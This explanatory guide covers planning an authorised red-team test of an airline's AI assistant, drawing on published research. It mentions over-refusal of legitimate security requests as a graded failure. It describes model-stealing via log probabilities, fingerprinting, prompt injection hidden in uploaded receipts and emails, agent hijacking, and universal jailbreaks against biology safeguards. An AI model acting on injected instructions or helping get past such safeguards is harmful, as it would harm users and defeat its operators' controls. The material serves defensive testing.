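Beta flags are labels that a customer sends to switch on a feature before general release. They usually contain a date, but this may not be the launch date. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic announced a feature that keeps a long conversation on its server, so the customer sends only the new messages with each later request. The flag for it is dated 12 August, so a tester who took that as the launch date would have been wrong by almost three months.

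The change history shows when the provider added or altered something. Three entries illustrate how much a tester can infer:

- OpenAI rewrote its Python library for version 1, released on 6 November 2023, as OpenAI notes on the package's page. If the airline's engineers once published sample code in the older style, they probably wrote it for a library from before that date. The assistant may have changed completely since then.
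- Anthropic's version 0.100.0, of 6 May 2026, added support for managed agents that work in groups, according to NewReleases' *pypi anthropic 0.100.0* (2026). Customers could use the feature through the library from then on, but the entry is no evidence that the airline did.
- Anthropic's version 1.12.0, of 7 October 2026, added beta tools that let a model operate a browser or a computer. The library itself applies the customer's rules on which web addresses the browser may open, and it runs the customer's approval step.

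The entry for version 1.12.0 is the most useful to a tester because it shows where a safeguard runs. If a business uses these tools, the address rules run in its own software, so the business, rather than Anthropic, might be responsible for fixing a failure there.

### What stays on the provider's servers

No client library contains the provider's server-side filters. A type definition may include a field for the category of a refusal, but the provider can retrain the filter that assigns the category without changing the library. Client libraries do not contain hidden instructions either. The library has a place for a system prompt, but the text of the airline's prompt is in the airline's software, and the provider may add instructions of its own.

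The code also doesn't show routing, in which the server may pass a request to a different model from the one the developer named. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)* reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, three classifiers could redirect a request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who recorded only the model name in her request might have attributed the older model's answer to Fable 5. Studies of commercial services have tried to infer such details from the answers, which requires interacting with the target.

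Anthropic's library can also send requests to undocumented addresses on the server, for developers who need a feature before the library supports it. This option does not reveal which addresses exist. Guessing them would be active scanning, and no one is authorised to do that just because the library makes it easy.

### The Claude Code exposure

Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in version 2.1.88 of the package on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the code on 31 March 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that the package included a source map, a file that links the code a computer runs to the code programmers wrote. The Hacker News (2026) put the exposed code at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines.

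Anthropic confirmed that it had exposed Claude Code's source code and blamed human error in packaging, "not a security breach". It said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the leak exposed the software around the model but not the model's weights. This software gives the model instructions for using tools and provides some of its guardrails. Roy Paz, an outside security researcher, told Nolan that such details could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around safeguards. Paz also thought somebody had bypassed the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

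Anthropic withdrew the version and sent copyright notices to GitHub, where people had posted copies. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, and PiunikaWeb (2026) found that at least one was a developer's copy with no leaked code. Anthropic said this was unintentional. It later narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which relays a report by PC Mag.

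It is less clear whether a good-faith tester may use such material. Anthropic's bug bounty policy, published five weeks later, does not mention accidental publication. Its ban on keeping data may not apply, because npm is not Anthropic's system and people who installed version 2.1.88 in the usual way were using an official package.

How the tester got the code therefore matters. Someone who noticed the file after an ordinary installation did nothing wrong by receiving it, and reporting it promptly would fit the spirit of the policy. But anyone who searched for a copy after Anthropic withdrew the package would know that the company objected. The code also remained proprietary. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026) classes its spread as a violation of intellectual property rights, though an AI system wrote that assessment, so it carries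 little legal weight.

Real attackers can read the leaked code, so a tester who ignores it imitates a less informed adversary. She can address this by stating in the threat model that the adversary may know the code, then asking Anthropic for written permission to use it or for an authorised copy. Without permission, she can cite news reports that the code was exposed but should leave its contents out of her work. A promise not to sue over vulnerability research does not clearly cover copying a company's private code.

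### How documentation misleads

Documentation goes out of date quickly. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's guide to its Python library described a client that sent 2023-06-01 as its API version. Version 2.0.0, released on 21 October, sends 2026-10-21 by default. Version 1.0.0 was released on 20 August, according to Blake Crosley's *Anthropic Python SDK 1.0 Migration* (2026), so two major versions came out in about nine weeks. A tester who saved the guide in September would have had an outdated description of the library by November.

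The system card for Fable 5.1 still describes that model correctly, but Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If a business has switched to 5.2, its testers need information about that version.

Even an up-to-date page may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) cover the API, the client libraries and the developer console, and direct readers to separate pages for the Claude apps and Claude Code. Someone who reads only the platform notes could conclude that a chat app had not changed when Anthropic had updated it the day before.

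A page may also describe a different product tier from the one under test. On 7 October, Anthropic restricted a web-reading tool in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, to addresses that had already appeared in certain parts of a session. It did this to reduce the risk of data leaking through a web request. A tester cannot conclude from this announcement that an assistant built differently has the same protection.

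Differences between accounts can be harder to notice. With Fable 5.1, the API checks whether client software has edited earlier parts of a conversation in ways that conflict with the model's later reasoning. By default, such edits trigger an error only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two testers running the same program on the same model could therefore get different results if only one of their accounts was created before that date. Results can also differ by cloud platform, since some Claude models accept an older computer-use tool only on Amazon Bedrock.

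### An evidence table for the airline

Testers can control these errors by recording the source of each belief. Suppose the airline's team prepares its table in mid-November 2026, and the airline's privacy notice names Anthropic as the model provider. The airline's documents below are invented, but the Anthropic entries are real.

| Claim | Source | Date | Confidence | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
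| Anthropic supplies the model | Airline's privacy notice | 3 August 2026 | High | Ask the airline's contact person |
| The assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Engineer's blog post | 12 February 2026 | Low: the post is old, and Anthropic plans to retire the model on 30 November | Have the airline's engineers check the exact identifier |
| It can read a customer's booking | Help page | 9 October 2026 | High | Log in as test customer A and ask for A's departure time |
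| It opens expense claims by itself | Help page inviting customers to upload receipts | 9 October 2026 | Medium: a member of staff may open the claim | Upload an agreed receipt and have claims staff check who created the record |
| It searches the airline's policy pages | App-store screenshot with a link below a reply | 21 June 2026 | Medium | Ask about baggage and look for a link |
| It can issue vouchers | Job advertisement about automating compensation | 14 September 2026 | Low: this may be a plan | Ask the contact person |
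| Anthropic can restrict one passenger without restricting the airline | Anthropic's release notes | 20 October 2026 | High that the feature exists; unknown whether the airline uses it | Ask whether the airline's requests include user profiles |
| Anthropic keeps test conversations for 30 days | Anthropic's release notes for Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Low: the airline may use another model | Check the model and the airline's contract |

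The confidence column shows how likely each claim is to be true of the airline's current assistant, so a claim from an official page can get a low rating. Anthropic's statement about data retention is reliable for Fable 5.2, but the only evidence about which model the airline uses points to a different one. The engineer's post is more directly relevant to the assistant, but it is nine months old.

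Several pages that repeat one report count as a single source. If three travel websites report that the airline's assistant issues vouchers, but all quote the same job advertisement, the claim is still a guess about the airline's plans.

Confirmation can also give testers grey-box knowledge, such as the exact model identifier or whether the airline uses profiles. The contact person should therefore tell the attack team only what it needs to stay within the rules. It may still be better to tell the team about the vouchers, since a tool that can give away money may deserve its own threat model.

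Testers can confirm three of the claims by using the assistant as a customer would, with a test account and an agreed receipt. They should wait until the airline and the provider have authorised the work, then recheck the dates in the table before logging in.

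## What a service's own answers disclose: studies of commercial models

The airline's testers can check three claims in their evidence table with only a test account and an agreed receipt. This is ordinary-use observation, or learning about a target by using it as a normal customer would.

The results can answer questions that the published documents leave open. If no one on the claims staff created the record for the receipt, the assistant probably opened the claim itself. But a correct departure time for test customer A doesn't show whether the booking tool would refuse to fetch test customer B's booking. Asking for B's booking would be active testing, regardless of how the tester worded the request.

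Testers need authorisation even for ordinary use, because they do things that would get a real customer into trouble. A passenger who uploaded an invented receipt, for example, would be making a false claim. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) also warn that identifying an application's model without authorisation could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. They tested their method only on applications they controlled.

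### How output scores reveal a model's width

A customer with direct access to a provider's API can learn more about a model than someone who can only talk to a chatbot built on it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such access to measure part of the internal structure of several OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector, where h is the model's width. Its final layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Width often increases with a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret for GPT-4 and PaLM-2.

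The vocabulary is usually much larger than the model's width, h. The smallest LLaMA models have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores. This leaves a pattern in the scores that a customer can detect.

In a toy model with h = 2 and three possible tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", W could map the hidden vector (a, b) to the scores a, b and a + b.

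| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores for "yes", "no", "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| Third | (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7) |

A customer who sees only the last column can notice that the third list is the sum of the first two. Every later list will also be a combination of those two. For example, (5, 5, 10) is twice the first plus the second. The lists have three entries but vary in only two independent directions, so their rank is 2, and the customer has found h without seeing a hidden vector.

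In general, if Q is the matrix whose columns are the score lists, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed h, and it equals h when W and H both have rank h. This condition requires at least h prompts and holds in practice for large models. Rounding errors keep the singular values beyond the h-th from being exactly zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the singular values drop sharply.

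They first tried this on six open models of known width, and their estimates were within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, then established that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same scores also reveal most of the information in W, but not all of it, because a different matrix with correspondingly different hidden vectors would give identical scores.

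### What OpenAI allowed and what it changed

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of token scores. But OpenAI and Google let customers see the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They also offered a logit bias setting, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Developers use it for harmless purposes, such as restricting a model to permitted answers. A customer could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list.

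Carlini and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models, because they could not get advance permission for any others. The costs below are for API queries.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
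| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish two of them. The researchers write in one passage that they extracted the layer from all five models, but their results list the extraction as not attempted on three of them, to protect the weights. They later deleted the data.

According to the web page for the paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers discovered the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several that were not. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine logit bias with log probabilities, which makes the attack much more expensive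 but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer and no obvious way to reach the layer before it. The published attack also doesn't work on many newer models. Microsoft lists logit bias and log probabilities among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that the GPT-5 series does not support log probabilities.

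A tester reading the documentation in 2023 could have found both settings, and neither looked dangerous on its own. A threat model for API customers should therefore list every setting they can change and consider what customers could learn by combining them.

The airline's passengers cannot change any of these settings. Finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model also took up to 40 million queries, which would take about 365 years under a cap of 300 messages a day. An adversary with an account at the model provider faces neither limit, so the threat model has to specify which interface the adversary uses.

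### Identifying the model behind an application

Asking a model to identify itself often produces a wrong answer. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and that several other models gave theirs as ChatGPT. This usually happens because developers trained the models on text from OpenAI's models. A business can also give its assistant another name in the system instructions.

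LLMmap relies on a model's fingerprint, the way it answers a fixed set of questions. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which developers usually add on purpose.

Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, whatever its instructions. They chose eight from about 50 candidates, which included questions about who made the model, requests for dangerous instructions, sentences in mixed languages, and wording borrowed from prompt injection. A small classifier compares the replies with those of 42 known models. The researchers trained it on simulated applications with varied system instructions, randomness settings and retrieval, and tested it on instructions and settings not used in training.

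LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. Most of its errors on Llama-3-70B involved closely related models, such as another company's fine-tuned version of it. Accuracy fell to about 81% for models that Pasquini and colleagues added to the database without retraining the classifier. They think people would mainly use the tool by adding models this way, since companies keep releasing new ones.

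Some of LLMmap's questions count as active testing because they ask for something the model should refuse. The classifier also works with everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, although it needs more of them. A customer can therefore identify a model without typing anything that looks suspicious.

### Testing whether two services match

A tester may want to check whether a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then use a statistical test to check whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution.

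Their test compares replies to the same prompt character by character and counts the positions where they agree. Let S be the average agreement between two replies from the service, T the average between two from the trusted copy, and C the average between one reply from each. The test statistic is

S + T − 2C

If the two sources are identical, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If replies from the same source agree in 20 places on average, but replies from different sources agree in only 12, the result is 16. To judge whether a result this large could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the random groups differ at least as much.

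In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models as providers might, for example by quantisation, which saves money by storing the weights less precisely. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an alteration about three times in four.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them, or 35%, differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original Llama model about as much as that model differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

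A difference could come from quantisation, a watermark or a faulty setting, so it does not prove deceit. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper declares this interest and says the company did not know about the work before publication.

### Silent changes and partial substitution

Comparing a service's replies with its earlier ones shows whether the service has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities with earlier ones. Checking every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

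Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and eleven across 71 at Chutes. Their method detects any systematic change, including new hardware, so the providers did not necessarily swap models. Some changes do matter to users. On three occasions in 2025, people using Grok on the social network X received a version with altered system instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a faulty update for the other.

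This kind of monitoring relies on log probabilities, one of the features that exposed the width of OpenAI's models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same leak, argued that customers' ability to detect changes outweighed the harm to providers. That argument seems strong, given how little harm Carlini and colleagues could identify. But when Chauvin and colleagues requested log probabilities through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

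Substitution is harder to detect when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case using only the replies, measuring how surprising each would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's settings shift this measure for all the replies together, so the tester corrects for that shift. If a substitute model wrote some of the replies, a few remain surprising after the correction.

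With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 arrangements. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. It failed completely in one arrangement, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing, a rival method, detected none of the 10% substitutions in a comparison, but the researchers who ran the comparison had developed API-TAIL. API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it for closed models such as Claude.

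In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the endpoints failed LLMmap's identity check. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

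A red team that tests a model through a reseller could misjudge its safety. Under one jailbreak method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness when accessed through Google, but about 0.67 through resellers. Under another method, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller (0.04) than through OpenAI (0.02).

Zhang and colleagues also checked the methods on six endpoints whose true models they knew. LLMmap was right 96% of the time. Model Equality Testing was right 88% of the time and missed almost 19% of substitutions. This suggests that both methods still worked on models of GPT-5's generation, once the researchers had extended LLMmap's list. But GPT-5 is no longer new, and the test covered only three endpoints that served the advertised model and three that didn't.

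LLMmap did much worse at tracing modified models to their originals. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), its first guess was right in only 5 of 22 cases. A dishonest provider may also imitate another model's fingerprint, a risk that *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, but not proof.

### How a false match would mislead the airline's testers

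Suppose the airline's assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the engineer wrote in an old blog post, and the testers use the original LLMmap. The 42 models it can identify include Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Sonnet 4.5. The standard classifier always picks one of the 42, so it might return "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and the testers would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

They would then look up published attacks on the older model and spend most of their daily messages trying them. If Anthropic had since fixed those weaknesses, the attacks would fail, and the airline would read that its assistant resists known attacks when nobody had tried the ones relevant to the model it actually uses. If an attack did succeed, the report to Anthropic would name the wrong model, and Anthropic's staff might be unable to reproduce the failure.

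The airline's filters make such errors more likely. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced refusals and statements of identity with one stock sentence, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Many businesses replace such answers in a similar way for reasons unrelated to fingerprinting.

False alarms are also a problem when substitution is rare. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of those that had substituted another model. At those rates, if 20 services in 1,000 had substituted a model, it would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag about 29 honest ones, so roughly 60% of its alarms would be mistaken. The airline buys its model directly from Anthropic, so an alarm there deserves even more doubt.

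### Checking identity before and during the test

The most reliable check is for the airline's contact person to compare the engineers' record with the provider's exact model identifier. Replies are more useful for detecting later changes, because the airline can log its own edits but may not know about the provider's.

| Method | What it needs | Use on the airline's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Eight questions and a database that includes the model | Only with permission for the dangerous requests and injection wording |
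| Model Equality Testing | About 200 to 250 replies from each source | Yes, by comparing the assistant with its own earlier replies |
| Log probability tracking | An interface that returns log probabilities | No, because the chat window returns only text |
| API-TAIL | About 200 replies and the model's weights | No, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights |

Before active testing, the team could ask 20 ordinary questions ten times each, always in a new conversation, and save the replies. Questions with stable answers, such as what to do about a damaged suitcase, are useful for this. If the answers later change because the airline has edited its policy pages, detecting the change is still useful, since those pages are part of the target.

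A full comparison takes 200 messages, or two-thirds of a daily cap of 300. The team could run it at the start and end of the test and whenever a release note suggests a change, with a much smaller check each morning. The smaller check will miss subtle changes. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each morning's check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 working days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When a check indicates a change, the team should repeat it on new replies before stopping work.

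If the second check gives the same result, the testers should record the time, ask the contact person what happened, and report earlier and later results separately. Suppose the assistant disclosed a booking in 3 of 60 conversations, all among the 30 before the change. The overall rate of 5% would describe neither version, because the assistant failed in 10% of conversations before the change and in none of the 30 after it.

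### When identity checks look like model copying

To prevent copying, some providers forbid bulk collection of replies, and they may object to identity checks on the same grounds. The objection clearly applies to the work of Carlini and colleagues, who needed millions of queries to extract part of a model. It is much weaker against a check that asks eight questions or collects 200 replies about damaged suitcases, since those replies would be of little use for training a model.

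The provider's software may still react to a tester's pattern of queries. Carlini and colleagues mention detecting suspicious queries as a possible defence, but note that attackers can often evade detection. Honest testers won't try to evade it, so they may be more likely than attackers to lose their accounts.

Even a few messages can cause problems if their content looks like misuse. LLMmap's requests for dangerous instructions could trigger a filter on the first message. Asking how a model reached its answer can also be risky. Microsoft warns that trying to extract a model's raw reasoning may lead to throttling or suspension.

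The airline should therefore describe the identity checks when it asks for the provider's consent. The request can include the exact questions and a promise that nobody will train a model on the replies, along with the test accounts and message cap from the rules of engagement. If the provider accepts the ordinary questions but refuses the dangerous ones, the testers can drop the dangerous ones and rely on the contact person for the model's name.

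## Matching the test to the attacker: Microsoft's method and the ChatGPT Agent tests

The airline's testers now have a table of evidence about what the assistant can do. To turn it into a threat model, they have to work out who might misuse those functions, how, and what harm would follow.

### How Microsoft's red team describes an attack

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team describes attacks using five components, which it calls an ontology:

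- The system is the complete model or application under test.
- The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the steps that reproduce it.
- The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that results.

The team recommends starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. Testers who start from a favourite technique are less likely to find something that matters in the real world. The impact depends heavily on how a company uses the model. The same model could help write stories or summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake in a medical summary could do far more harm.

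One of the team's published cases concerns an application that used generative AI to process videos. The actor was a hostile user. The testers scanned the services behind the application, found an outdated video-processing component, and uploaded a specially made file. The weakness was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests the attacker could not make directly. The impact was unauthorized access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

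This case matters to the airline because its assistant also accepts uploads, and the flaw was in ordinary software rather than the model. The airline's rules forbid testers from uploading malicious files, so they could not repeat the attack. The airline's engineers could instead check whether the software that opens receipts is up to date.

In another case, the actor was an average user of an image generator. To look for bias, the team asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, repeated each prompt 50 times, and counted the genders by hand. The team argues that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose.

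The ontology doesn't include how likely an attack is or what evidence would rule it out. The team warns that individual frameworks are often too restrictive and encourages others to adapt this one, so the airline's testers can record, for each threat, the evidence that supports it and the evidence that would refute it.

### Three hypotheses about the airline's assistant

The system is the airline's assistant in all three hypotheses.

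| | Instructions hidden in a receipt | Exposure of another customer's booking | False refund promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A claimant who wants money he is not owed | A stranger who knows a passenger's surname | An honest passenger whose flight was cancelled |
| Access | One customer account and the upload button | One customer account, for an afternoon | The chat window |
| Route | Text in the file tells the model to treat the claim as valid | The stranger asks about the passenger's trip, and the model calls the booking tool | The passenger asks an ordinary question, and the model misstates the rules |
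| Suspected weakness | The model confuses the contents of a file with instructions | The booking tool relies on the model to decide who may see a record | The model puts the refund rules into its own words |
| Impact | The airline pays a false claim | The stranger learns where and when the passenger is travelling | The passenger spends money she cannot recover, or the airline pays a refund its rules do not allow |
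| Supporting evidence | A help page invites customers to upload receipts, and the assistant may open claims by itself | A help page offers to look up bookings | A screenshot suggests that the assistant answers from the policy pages |
| What would refute it | The model never reads the file, or staff check every receipt before payment | The tool returns only the logged-in customer's records, whatever the model requests | The assistant displays refund rules only as fixed text written by staff |

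The receipt hypothesis resembles an example from Microsoft's team, in which a scammer sends someone an email containing hidden instructions for their AI assistant to display a malicious link when it summarises the email. The assistant's user is the victim there, whereas the airline's dishonest claimant is the user himself. An honest passenger could also upload a receipt from a dishonest hotel. That case would need a separate entry, because the hotel has no account with the airline and never sees the assistant's reply.

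A failed attack would not refute any of these hypotheses, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. Facts about the assistant's design are better evidence than a failed attack. Microsoft's red team advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may write anything, and that a model given private information may reveal it. A control outside the model, such as a permission check in the booking tool, would therefore be the most convincing refutation.

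Some design facts would refute only part of a hypothesis. If claims staff check every payment but read only the assistant's summary of the receipt, hidden text might mislead them too. The testers should therefore ask whether staff approve claims and what they see on their screens.

The hypotheses also need different tests. A dishonest claimant might gain a few hundred pounds, so he is unlikely to pay for an expensive attack but could easily type a sentence into a receipt. The refund hypothesis has no attacker, so the testers should ask ordinary questions and count the mistakes. If passengers asked 10,000 refund questions a month and the assistant got 0.5% wrong, it would mislead about 50 people.

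### Three ways to test the wrong thing

A test has threat-model alignment when the tester's access, tools and goals match those of the adversary the test is meant to represent. A test can fall short of this in several ways.

One mistake is to test the bare model when attackers use the product. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model, which is the neural network, from the product built on it and the system, which also includes the product's surroundings, such as its users, engineers and monitoring. If the airline's testers sent their questions straight to the model provider's API, they could not discover whether the booking tool checks permissions. They might also report a dangerous answer that the airline's filter would have blocked.

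Another mistake is to give testers more or less access than the attacker has. Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether attackers know which model they face, how many attackers there are, and whether they can keep probing the model. They argue that a realistic attack on a black-box service should assume a limited number of queries, because the provider can ban users and fix flaws. By contrast, an attacker who has a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

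Testers with too little access may miss attacks that any customer could make. Many studies send a single message and score the reply, but Wang and colleagues report that models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable over several turns. The stranger using the airline's assistant could keep the same conversation going for hours, so a tester limited to one message per conversation would underestimate him.

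The remaining mistake is testing for harms that nobody would pursue. A tester might get the baggage assistant to explain how ransomware works, but a criminal could find the same explanation in a library. Wang and colleagues want testers to start with what a particular product should and should not do. They note that violent material may be suitable in a tool for novelists but not in one that teaches children mathematics.

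The drawback of this advice is that a company's specification may omit harms the company would rather ignore. Wang and colleagues accept that research on AI's wider effects on society needs definitions of harm that don't depend on a developer's policy, and they ask testers to look for problems outside the specification too. A rule about attackers' goals also can't cover every harm. Nobody is trying to bring about the false refund promise, for example, but it may still harm passengers.

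No test matches a real attack exactly, so Wang and colleagues ask testers to report how the two differ in skill, resources, motivation and environment. They also warn against trusting attack success rates. A team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops can report a 100% success rate. If it had also tried 99 attacks that failed, the rate would be 1%, even though the model was just as vulnerable.

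### Scale AI's cyber-misuse tests

Wang and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments. Scale benefits if customers believe that standard benchmarks are not enough and that each product needs its own test. But Microsoft's team, which tests its own company's products, also recommends realistic attacks on whole systems.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) did worst, producing violations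 on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

Oathout and colleagues also describe how Scale's graders rate a finding. The graders first judge the request without reading the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the request look worse and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They then judge how much the reply would help the user cause harm. Working scanning software is a medium finding if the user wanted to check his own code and a critical one if he named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, since most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders.

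The grading system accounts for the attacker's situation, but the September test was less realistic. Each prompt was a single message, although Wang and colleagues had advised testers to prioritise longer conversations. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run code. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

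The results are also hard to convert into an attacker's chances of success. A criminal with the open-weight model could retrain it to refuse less, so 44% probably understates what he could get. A criminal using a closed model might raise his success rate by trying again over several messages, but he might also lose his account long before sending 1,849 suspicious prompts. The figures are better evidence of how the six models compare under identical conditions than of how often real attacks would succeed.

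### What two governments could see of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and read connected accounts such as a user's Google Drive. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested it under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes what each could see.

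| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could an outsider take control of the agent? | Could a user get forbidden help with biology? |
| What it tested | The released product, after early access that helped it understand the architecture | Prototype safeguards and the complete product |
| Inside information | An early understanding of the architecture | Internal policy guidance, details of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors |
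| Special conditions | None that OpenAI mentions | Versions of the model with some guardrails removed, some safeguards switched off, and no account bans |

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), CAISI and the British testers also had early access to prototypes to test the biological safeguards with queries that OpenAI supplied. CAISI's access to the released product was closest to a customer's, although its early access gave it a head start. The British testers had grey-box access and could examine parts of the service separately.

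The British AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. Both governments' accounts are short and refer readers to the companies for details. Nearly everything known about the findings therefore comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish and had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success.

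### How the findings changed the testers' view

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers at first thought that other protections in the product would block attackers from using them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

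The two flaws had not changed, but the testers now knew how to get from the weakness to the impact. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

Bounty rules that demand a working demonstration could discourage testers from reporting flaws like these while they still seem harmless. The airline's testers should tell its engineers about such flaws anyway, because the engineers may know of another weakness that completes the attack. For example, the assistant might refuse a typed request for someone else's booking but obey the same request written in a receipt. The receipt and booking hypotheses would then describe parts of one attack.

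The British institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. By the time ChatGPT Agent came out in July, four rounds of testing had produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing.

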